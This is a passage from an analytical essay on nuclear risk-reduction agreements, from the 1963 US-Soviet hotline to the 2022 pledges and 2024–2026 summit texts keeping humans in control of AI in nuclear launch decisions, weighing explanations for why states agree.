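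Concessions are the most direct test of the low-cost explanation, but measuring them requires estimating what a state would have done without the agreement. Its earlier policy is a reasonable guide. The United States had already promised human involvement in 2022, so it gave up little by repeating the promise in 2024, whatever China gave up. The concessions a state seeks can also indicate its aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A state that asks a rival to give up what the rival does best is probably seeking an advantage, even if it says it wants to prevent accidents.

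Refusals may be the most revealing evidence, because governments seldom have a reason to fake them. A state that accepts a sentence because it fears disaster should accept it in any forum, since the danger is the same in New York as in Lima. If it refuses in one of them, fear can't be the whole explanation. A promise that requires nothing of the state should be just as easy to repeat, so a refusal also weakens the explanation that states agree because they give up little, unless the second text requires more. Analysts therefore need to compare the texts clause by clause before drawing any conclusion from a vote. Where the wording is the same, the most likely reasons for refusing are the forum, the sponsor or the audience, all of which suggest a concern for standing.

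Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in how others read it. A former official who pushed for a pledge has reason to remember it as difficult and important, and an expert who attended unofficial talks has reason to think they mattered. Coe and Vaynman find, partly from memoirs and Politburo accounts, that Soviet leaders came to see the military's resistance to inspections as a cover for waste and incompetence. That may be true, but politicians who had won an argument against generals would also want to describe it that way.

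Readouts, the meeting summaries that each government publishes separately, have a similar problem because each government chooses what its own audience will see. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Chinese readout affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American passages that War on the Rocks quotes are about a new dialogue and a channel for incidents. Words that appear in both readouts are therefore better evidence of agreement than words in only one. A memoir is most believable where it records something its author would rather have left out.

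## The United States and the Soviet Union, 1958 to 1987

Three Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow about nuclear command and control are now old enough for historians to read many of the papers behind them. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971 and created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. The American side is better documented. The State Department has published 25 printed volumes of documents on foreign policy in the Kennedy years alone, one of them on arms control, while historians of Soviet policy depend much more on memoirs.

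### The hotline

Officials and writers proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders years before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea to at least 1958, when nothing came of it. Early supporters included Thomas Schelling; Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff; and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor who lobbied the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, during an American visit. Objections from officials in both countries delayed the link, according to *High-Stakes Hotline*, an article in the local newspaper 27east.

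By early 1962 both governments had nevertheless put the idea into their draft treaties on general and complete disarmament, which they submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* records that the drafts included rapid and reliable communications between heads of state. The drafts aimed to abolish national armed forces almost entirely, so the hotline depended on a treaty that had little chance of success.

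During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages typically took six hours to deliver, according to 27east, and Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter proposing a settlement. Before the Americans had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived demanding that they remove their missiles from Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded cables. Khrushchev resorted to public radio to save time. In a letter of 28 October, later published by the State Department, Kennedy told him that he was answering the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me".

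It is less clear that faster messages would have ended the crisis sooner, although 27east reports that White House advisers thought so. The confusion over the two letters let Kennedy answer the first in public and leave the issue of Turkey to a private conversation between his brother Robert and Dobrynin. Miller also warns that speed can do harm when leaders need time or some ambiguity to back down. But the delays showed that two leaders who both wanted to avoid a war could stumble into one because a message came late.

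The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on the link less than eight months after the crisis ended, following at least four years in which the idea had made no progress. On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war "Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". It proposed the link, advance notice of large military movements, observation posts and exchanges of military missions. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link but not the other measures. The two governments signed on 20 June and opened the line on 30 August.

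This is about the strongest evidence there is that shared fear leads to cooperation. The idea, the governments and the negotiating forum were all in place before October 1962, and the crisis was the most obvious change. Preparation helps explain the speed, since diplomats could take one item from texts they already had. Moscow accepted a telegraph line, which revealed nothing, but not observation posts, which would have put foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts this pattern.

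The explanation that states cooperate when it requires little of them also has some force here, though neither state could have built a hotline alone, unlike issuing a statement. The drawbacks were mainly political. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party attacked the Kennedy administration for opening a hotline with a sworn enemy before it had one with proven friends.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) created a link between the two governments "for use in time of emergency". It made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory and required it to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. It did not require either government to send or answer messages. The link consisted of a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier that, under the annex (online at the Federation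 of American Scientists), would take over if the cable failed. The link had no telephone, and each side wrote in its own language.

American officials wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies. FAS's history of the agreement gives the example of a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two states directly and moved too fast for normal consultation. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

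Leaders have used the line mainly when wars between other countries threatened to draw them in. They exchanged twenty messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, in which they backed opposite sides. President Lyndon Johnson used them to assure Moscow that he too was trying to restrain Israel. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Johnson's information about a halt to the fighting in Syria was wrong, and threatened military action that might lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

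Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. But Kosygin could have made the same threat through his ambassador, and it would have reached Johnson later, leaving him less time to press the Israelis. A better criticism is that a hotline does not make the messages friendly. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and Jimmy Carter claimed to have used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to War on the Rocks, the United States also used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

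The hotline could serve leaders before a nuclear war, but probably not during one. Schelling had valued communication as a way to limit a war and to stop one that nobody intended. But in 1991 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball concluded that the hotline could not survive a strategic nuclear exchange, and a Harvard group had reached much the same view in 1983.

### The accidents agreement of 1971

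No crisis comparable to Cuba preceded the next agreement. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, which made accidents a real concern, but neither crash led to a confrontation with Moscow. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, gave officials a regular place to discuss the risk of accidents. According to FAS, negotiators at those talks worked on the accident measures and an improved hotline at the same time. Gerard Smith, who had favoured a direct link a decade earlier, led the American delegation.

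In 1970 the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, suggested that the two governments also agree to act together against a "provocative" nuclear attack by a third country. The Nixon administration understood him to mean China and refused. The agreement that the two foreign ministers signed on 30 September 1971 therefore deals with each side's own weapons and warning systems.

Each party undertook to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, by whatever means it thought necessary. Each would notify the other immediately of an accident or other unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and would try to make the weapon harmless. Each would also report at once if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects or suffered interference, where either event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each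 would give advance notice of planned missile launches that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The parties would use the hotline for urgent notices.

A companion agreement of the same day added satellites to the hotline, although Miller notes that they did not enter service until January 1978.

The clause on warning systems is closest to present worries about AI, and it has the poorest record. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a Soviet attack. Leonid Brezhnev protested privately to Carter a few days later, after newspapers had reported it. The Soviet government kept the false alarm of September 1983 secret for years. Each government could conclude that it didn't have to give notice, because the duty applied only if the event might lead to war, and each judged that for itself. A state also has a reason to stay silent, since reporting a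 false alarm shows the enemy that the state's warning system is unreliable.

The clause on launches has worked much better. Missile tests are planned, and the other side's satellites and radars will detect them anyway, so giving notice has little downside. Failing to give it could cause an alarm that both sides would regret. This suggests that notification works best for events the other side can see, although it may show only that a planned test is less embarrassing to admit than a fault.

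The institutional explanation fits this case well, because officials who were already meeting about something else produced a detailed text with no recent scare to hurry them. But the first obligation fits just as well with the explanation that states cooperate when an agreement requires little of them. Both governments already had good reason to prevent unauthorised use of their own weapons, and neither let the other check that it was doing so.

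### The centres of 1987

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers grew out of a revived fear of war and a long period of preparation. After détente broke down, US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres to help contain a nuclear incident. Some early plans would have put American and Soviet officers in the same building. Critics in the Pentagon worried that such a centre would leak intelligence or let Moscow spread false information during a crisis. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their governments signed an agreement on a much more modest version in September 1987.

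The agreement required each country to open a national centre, maintain a direct link to the other's and hold regular meetings, normally at least once a year. Initially the centres had to transmit notices of missile launches under the 1971 agreement and a separate agreement on incidents at sea. Either side could send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the centres became operational in 1988 and use a separate system similar to the hotline's. The hotline is reserved for heads of government, while staff at the centres pass on the information that arms control agreements require.

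The resulting offices did more routine work than the joint crisis centre in the early plans would have done, and were probably more durable. Later treaties gave their staff regular paperwork, so both sides knew that the equipment worked. In 2013 the two governments extended the offices' role to cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, though some journalists reported at the time that the message went through the offices' cyber channel.

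Political hostility has damaged this kind of exchange but has not ended all of it. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Yet in November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, it notified the United States through the risk reduction channel shortly before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the city of Dnipro. A false alarm about that launch would have endangered Russia as well.

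### What Washington shared about locks

American officials also tried to make Soviet weapons safer by explaining how they guarded their own. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The leader or a senior command can hold the code, so a rogue officer, a thief or an ally who seizes the weapon cannot use it. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO countries.

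Locks that kept Soviet nuclear weapons from going off without Moscow's consent would make Americans safer too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American locks of this kind in a public speech on arms control at the University of Michigan, and officials intended Moscow to take note. But when China showed interest in getting help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington withheld the technology because it worried about revealing weapon designs.

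Jeffrey Ding, whose study Hatz summarises, attributes the difference to trust and the technology's complexity. The early lock was similar to a combination lock, and once Soviet engineers knew the principle they could build their own. A modern lock is part of the warhead's electronics. Helping another country install one would require engineers from both sides to discuss in detail how a warhead works, and each side would risk revealing weaknesses or useful design knowledge.

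The argument about the mechanism is convincing, but comparing Moscow with Beijing can't show how much each part of it mattered. The locks had become more complex and distrust had grown. By the end of the decade, American investigators were accusing China of stealing warhead designs. Washington may also have felt less need to help. China had a small arsenal and was believed to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so an unauthorised launch was a less pressing danger than with Soviet forces.

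Sharing safety technology might also increase risk, even if it reveals no secrets. Another study in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, models a technology race and finds that investing in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Locks could have had a similar effect in Europe, where they made it easier to keep thousands of weapons near the front. Nobody can say whether the added control outweighed this risk.

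Ding draws lessons for proposals to build "Permissive Action Links for AI", technical controls to prevent unauthorised use of a powerful system. In NC3, the equivalent of the early lock might be a procedure, such as requiring two officers to check the raw sensor data before an AI-generated warning goes further. One government could describe such a procedure to another in a paragraph. Helping a rival test its warning model for hidden faults would be more like sharing the later locks, because the tests would require access to the model or its data.

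### Whether experts changed Soviet policy

McNaughton had taught at Harvard Law School, and many others who shaped American arms control in the 1960s also came from universities and research institutes. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that an American epistemic community of such experts played a key role in creating a shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so leaders had no experience to help them judge how one would start or how to prevent it. They relied on theories from a fairly small group of strategists and scientists.

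Adler traces the idea that defences against missiles can make both sides less safe. If one state can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival can no longer be sure of retaliating. The rival then builds more missiles, and in a crisis either side may be tempted to strike early. American experts worked this out around 1960, and several of them then joined or advised the Kennedy administration.

They also took the argument to Soviet scientists, especially through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together researchers from both blocs. In January 1964 two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented it at a Pugwash meeting in India, where the Soviet participants were sceptical. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. Five years later Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty,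 which limited each country to two defended sites.

In Adler's account, the expert community was national rather than transnational. Its members developed the ideas at home, the American government adopted them as its negotiating position, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. The community was also a loose alliance of factions that disagreed about a good deal but united against common opponents. This makes the claim more believable, but it also gives much of the credit to the politicians who chose which experts to hear.

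One objection is that the two countries' interests would have produced the same treaty without Pugwash. Between 1967 and 1972 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in number of long-range missiles, so it had more to gain from a freeze. Its missile defence around Moscow performed poorly, and Soviet planners had reason to expect that the American system, which the US Senate had narrowly approved, would be better. By 1972 Soviet leaders might well have wanted to limit defences even if they had never heard of Pugwash. Satellites had also made it possible to verify an agreement without inspectors.

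Adler and his critics are partly explaining different things. Changing interests explain well why Moscow was ready to limit missile defences by 1972 after refusing in 1967, since the American argument had hardly changed. They explain less well why the two sides treated defences as a danger, which runs against ordinary intuition. The experts' influence is most plausible there, in the design of the bargain. They mattered less for the hotline. Schelling had thought about emergency communication before the Cuban crisis, but waiting half a day for a letter was enough to show Kennedy the problem.

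The 1990s give some idea of how political change affects such networks. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* applies Adler's concept to American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security after the Cold War and looks for the origins of that cooperation among scientists and strategists. Many of the initiatives showed promise but later faltered, which other writers have often blamed on high-level politics and changing national interests. If they are right, experts can start cooperation more easily than they can sustain it.

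### The missing Cold War conditions

Writers who apply this history to AI often point out that the Cold War rivalry was between two powers, that they were roughly equal, and that each could count the other's weapons. These three conditions matter to different degrees.

Rough parity was important for SALT and the ABM Treaty, but the two countries agreed to the hotline earlier, in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They agreed to it because each could still do terrible damage to the other. China's much smaller arsenal is therefore no reason to expect it to refuse a hotline or a notification agreement with Washington. It is a better reason to expect disagreement over numerical limits, which could fix China in an inferior position. Parity in AI is hard even to define, since a country may lead in civilian models and lag in military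 use.

A more serious problem is that AI is harder to observe than Cold War hardware. Observers could count silos and bombers and see missile tests from outside, and the most reliable notices of the Cold War concerned visible events such as these tests. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that AI, by contrast, is digital and can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters. A faulty model in a warning network would be hard to see from outside, much more like the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 than a missile test. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 will have the same difficulty if it relies on either side to report its own failures.

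The third condition was already weakening during the Cold War, as Semenov's proposal about China shows. Governments could extend hotlines to additional powers fairly easily by setting up more bilateral lines. Miller's list includes Moscow's links with Paris in 1966 and London in 1967, the lines that China opened with Russia and the United States in 1998, and one between India and Pakistan in 2004. Limits on weapons are much harder to extend this way. If Washington needs enough weapons to deter both Moscow and Beijing, each will see an American force larger than its own. According to War on the Rocks, there is little interest in new arms control in this three-sided competition, especially since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

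Kissinger and Allison identify two more differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading that of AI. Nuclear weapons also changed over decades, while AI may change before diplomats finish negotiating an agreement. Private development matters less inside NC3 because the state decides what to install, though it may buy a model that its own officers do not fully understand. Rapid change is a problem for detailed technical limits but much less of one for the hotline, which the parties have upgraded from teleprinters to satellites, fax and email without changing its purpose.

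The Cuban crisis also gave both leaders the same event to learn from. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them all. No AI accident has yet frightened Washington and Beijing as the Cuban crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, so officials and experts have had to argue from dangers that today's leaders have not experienced.

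## The American, British and French pledge, and the attempt to spread it

The first official promise to keep AI out of the launch decision began as an expert recommendation rather than a response to an accident or crisis. The recommendation came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body of experts that Congress created in 2018 and that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led. The United States adopted the idea in 2022, and Britain and France joined it the same year. The United States then spent more than two years trying to get other governments to make similar statements, with mixed results.

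### From the commission to the Nuclear Posture Review

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, urged the US government to declare that only people can authorise nuclear use, to include the declaration in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to do the same. The commission did not consider this a new policy, because a 2020 Pentagon handbook already required the president's explicit authorisation for nuclear use. It hoped that a public statement would make rivals less afraid of a sudden AI-enabled attack, but conceded that nobody could verify such pledges and that Russia and China might not share its concerns.

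The commission invoked the prisoner's dilemma to explain why a promise that nobody could check might still work. It reasoned that countries confident in each other's restraint would have less incentive to build launch systems that might start a war by accident. But trust alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by automating even if it is sure the others won't. The commission's reasoning fits the version of the earlier worked example in which a country that automates alone gets 3, not 5. In effect, the commission was assuming that automated launch offers little military advantage, which is close to the sceptics' explanation of why the pledge was so easy to make.

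In a footnote to the chapter, the commission says that AI should help with early warning and with combining data from several sensors, so it was not proposing a ban across NC3. In another footnote, it acknowledges that some leaders might automate a launch because they trust machines more than people to carry out the order, and it doubts that a political agreement would stop them. This possibility complicates the idea that leaders keep AI out of the launch decision to protect their own control, because a leader who fears that officers will refuse to launch might prefer a machine.

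A column in The Cipher Brief called the recommendation one of the commission's "most dramatic". Chris McGuire, who was working at the White House in mid-2021, told ChinaTalk in 2026 that he had suggested declaring that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers the Pentagon's reaction as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" In his account, the line got into the 2022 review almost because the department had "bigger fish to fry".

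In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi describes the more pressing problems. Nuclear specialists were arguing about how many weapons the United States needed, modernisation programmes were late and over budget, and Chinese and Russian ambitions were straining American guarantees to allies. Most specialists didn't see what AI would change. The drafters placed the sentence in a paragraph about unintended escalation, which covers the risk of accidental nuclear use.

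The pledge's history fits the institutional explanation much better than the idea that alarm about AI drove it. An expert body made a proposal, an official who knew about it took it up, and he put it in a policy document that was already due. According to McGuire, the officials responsible for the weapons were puzzled by the pledge, but if alarm had driven it, one would expect them to have asked for it. The history also fits the view that the pledge required little sacrifice, which helps explain why nobody removed it. A department that had planned to automate launch decisions, or thought it might want to, would have opposed it.

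This account depends heavily on the memory of one participant, McGuire, five years after the events. He promoted the pledge, and he looks far-sighted if everyone else missed its importance. But an official who wanted to improve his record would more likely say that he had won the argument than that his opponents were too busy to have one. Vaddi's description of the mood supports McGuire, although Vaddi says that McGuire was closer to the drafting, and the two gave their accounts in conversation with each other.

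The experts supplied the subject of the pledge, but its final wording was broader than they had proposed. The commission had written only about authorising nuclear use, and McGuire had suggested a statement about decisions. The published sentence also covers the actions that inform and execute the president's decision, although McGuire himself wants AI throughout that work. The drafters probably saw the broader wording as a description of current practice, because the Pentagon already required people to take part in those steps.

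### The joint paper of July 2022

Britain and France made the same promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they wrote with the United States for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York. The paper is dated 29 July 2022, before the Pentagon published its unclassified review on 27 October. Vaddi recalls that the two allies adopted versions of the American commitment "later that year", after the American review, which is right only if one counts from the classified version sent to Congress in March. The allies' officials must therefore have agreed on the text while the American review was still secret, which suggests close contact between the three bureaucracies.

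The three texts differ in what they ask of people and at which steps.

| Text | What people must do | Steps it covers | Whose decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, 2021 | Authorise nuclear use | The decision | The president's, and those of any state that makes the same pledge |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Stay "in the loop" | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | The president's, to start or end nuclear use |
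| Three-power paper, July 2022 | Keep "control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | "Sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |

Some of the changes were necessary. Britain's prime minister makes its launch decision, so a joint text could not refer only to a president. The word "sovereign" also leaves each government free to keep its own procedures. The paper does not mention ending nuclear use, so it is less clear that it covers an order to stop. "Control" sounds stronger than "in the loop", since a person can be in the loop without being able to change the outcome, but none of the three governments defined either term.

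The three governments introduced the sentence with the words "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were not changing anything, and none of them claimed to be making a sacrifice. This closely fits the explanation that states cooperate when they have to give up little. The promise could still matter, because a public commitment is harder to abandon than an unwritten practice.

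They also hoped that others would join, and offered the paper's nine steps to reduce nuclear risk, including the sentence on human control, as possible elements for the whole conference to endorse. But the paper's opening paragraph condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions". Russia could hardly have signed a document with that opening, whatever it thought about AI. The conference ended in August without an agreed text because Russia objected to passages on Ukraine. Only seven months earlier, Russia had joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

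### American rules, and what is still in force

The posture review described American policy to the public, and President Biden turned that policy into an instruction on 24 October 2024, when he signed a national security memorandum on AI. The White House framework issued with the memorandum forbids national security agencies from using AI in certain ways, including to remove the human in the loop from the actions that the posture review covers. An agency that built such a system would then have been disobeying the president, not just contradicting a strategy document.

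Congress legislated two months later, in the defence authorisation act for 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the relevant text. Most of it describes the benefits Congress expects from AI: stronger early warning and strategic communications, more efficient planning, and better computer models of the weapons in the stockpile. Congress then declares that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions.

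The section is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers execution but not the actions that inform a decision. But it also covers confirming that an order is genuine, a step missing from both the commission's recommendation and the later American statement with China. It contains no penalty, spending ban or duty to report, and its operative verb is "should".

In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the campaign group Encode says that it helped to develop key aspects of the section and led a coalition that included former defence officials, arms control experts and former National Security Council staff. It names Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs as the section's champions. This account is broadly credible, although advocacy groups have an interest in claiming credit. Markey and Lieu had introduced a bill in April 2023 that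 would have barred federal funding for any autonomous launch without meaningful human control. Congress passed something much weaker, which suggests that the campaigners put the subject on the agenda but others decided how binding the provision would be.

The statement with China may also have helped. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024), published just after the House committee released the final bill, linked the section to the position Biden shared with Beijing. By then Congress was endorsing a position that the president and a rival had both taken publicly, so the political risk was small.

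Some of these rules are more durable than others. A posture review expresses one administration's policy, and the next can replace it. The memorandum also depends on the president's authority. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the executive order under which Biden had commissioned it and ordered a review of the policies that followed from that order, so the memorandum's standing in late 2026 is doubtful. Section 1638 has no end date and will stay law until Congress changes it.

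The act for 2026 seems to have added little on AI in nuclear command and control. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, highlights five of the act's AI provisions, and none is about nuclear weapons. The bill for 2027 could do more. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework for military AI on 10 June 2026 that emphasises human judgement and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch among the Senate bill's provisions. Such a ban would go further than section 1638 because it would forbid something and would cover the launch decision itself.

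The proposed ban was not law when the House passed its own version of the NDAA in July, by 216 votes to 212. *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (Salem, 2026) describes that vote as mainly partisan. The two chambers must agree on one text before any ban can take effect.

### How the nuclear sentence left the Political Declaration

The United States first tried to spread the sentence beyond its two nuclear allies in February 2023, when it published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration was a set of voluntary guidelines that the United States wanted other states to endorse. Its nuclear sentence copied the three-power paper almost word for word, but changed "we will maintain" to "States should maintain". Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI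 and Autonomy* lists it second, after a guideline on legal reviews. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it a "cardinal proposal".

No other country publicly endorsed that version. The United States negotiated changes, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new text. Within two weeks the South China Morning Post reported 45 endorsements, and a year later there were 58.

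The November text no longer contained the nuclear sentence, and none of its ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the whole text with a commentary. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon official who had helped to develop the declaration. The commentary explains why the text says "minimize" bias rather than "eliminate" it, but doesn't mention that an earlier version had a nuclear sentence.

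The only detailed explanation comes from an outside researcher. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) reports that many signatories were reluctant to accept the sentence because they thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise the weapons. A state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may not want to sign a text on how their owners should manage them.

Depp does not name an official or a government as his source. He also wrongly writes that the new version dropped the commitment to keep discussing the principles and promoting them to others; the text in Steene and Jenks contains both. His account of the negotiations therefore calls for caution, but anyone can confirm the removal itself by comparing the versions. His explanation is plausible, and what happened in Seoul the following year gives it some support.

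Whatever the reason, Washington chose a larger coalition over the nuclear sentence. It gave up little by doing so, as Depp points out, because the 2022 review still bound American policy. Most of the new signatories had no nuclear weapons and so no launch decision to hand over. Few of the governments whose promise would have mattered most joined. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement* lists Israel among the 58 endorsers in November 2024, but not China, Russia or North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so leaving out the sentence probably made it easier for Israel to join.

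Depp thought the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states would be a better forum for the sentence and suggested moving it there. He expected resistance from Russia, which in his view champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control. As of March 2024, by his account, India, Pakistan and Israel had said nothing on the subject. According to Jensen and colleagues, India and Pakistan have since made the promise in some form, so the idea spread, but not through the declaration Washington had designed for that purpose.

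The declaration is also good evidence of how scholars and officials overlap. Penn Global, a University of Pennsylvania publication, credits the text to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist there who was on loan to the Pentagon as a deputy assistant secretary of defence. The university is writing about its own professor, though, and Steene and Jenks credit a number of people in two departments as well as allied governments. Horowitz also directs Perry World House, and he co-wrote the British surveys on automated threats and the study of automation bias among cadets. This overlap is close to what Peter Haas meant by an epistemic community. It also means that some of the leading research on human control comes from someone who helped write the policy, which is relevant when weighing that research.

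### Seoul and A Coruña

The nuclear sentence came back in September 2024, ten months after Washington had dropped it, at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. The Netherlands and South Korea had begun the series in The Hague. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint listed human control over nuclear use among the details new to the Seoul document. South Korean officials told Reuters that much of the document covered the same ground as the American declaration.

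The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" repeats the sentence from the three-power paper and adds a condition, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This wording let a government that favours disarmament endorse human control without accepting that the weapons should stay, as one would expect if Depp were right. If so, drafters could meet the 2023 objection by adding a short condition.

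GZERO Media (2024) reported that 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted the blueprint. RSIS (2025) counts the blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons among three points that could do most to develop norms on military AI. The United States endorsed the text. China sent a delegation but did not sign, and Fortune ran AFP's report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline overstates the blueprint, which was not binding and banned nothing. It also implies that China was refusing the nuclear sentence in particular.

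The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and its outcome document, the REAIM "Pathways to Action", again omitted the sentence. Its 28 paragraphs do not mention nuclear weapons, although they do mention artificial superintelligence. The document states that AI systems which support decisions should not replace human judgement, but it allows the degree of human involvement to vary with the circumstances. One of its suggestions, voluntary arrangements for communication in a crisis, resembles the Cold War hotline.

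Support had also shrunk. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, also from Reuters, reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. By July, the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories, including three nuclear-armed states: France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. The United States, China, Russia and India were not listed.

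In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu find the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They note that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. However, they are explaining why the summit did not adopt its own advisory commission's proposal for a legally binding agreement, and a voluntary sentence is a much smaller request. Britain, France and the United States had already accepted that sentence in 2022, and Britain was a co-host in Seoul when it reappeared. A general dislike of conditions cannot explain why those governments would accept the sentence in one year and leave it out in another.

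The American absence is easier to explain, at least in part. RSIS refers to tension with Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies, as well as worsening US-China relations. The text contained no sentence on nuclear weapons, so such a sentence cannot be why either country stayed away.

### Why China stayed out in Seoul

Two months after the Seoul summit, China accepted a shorter sentence from Washington on the decision to launch nuclear weapons. China's reasons for declining the earlier sentence can only be inferred, but its record on five related texts narrows the possibilities.

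| Text | Nuclear sentence | United States | China | States in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | More than 50 |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Yes | Author | No | None publicly, apart from the author |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No | Author | No | 58 by November 2024 |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | More than 60 |
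| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | No | 45 by July 2026 |

The simplest explanation is the difference in wording. The Seoul sentence, like the American promise of 2022, covers warning, advice and transmission, while the shorter sentence does not. If the Chinese military wants AI in its early-warning network and would rather not discuss how people supervise it, it has reason to refuse the Seoul sentence but not the shorter one. We would expect such a refusal if states agree only to commitments that restrict them little.

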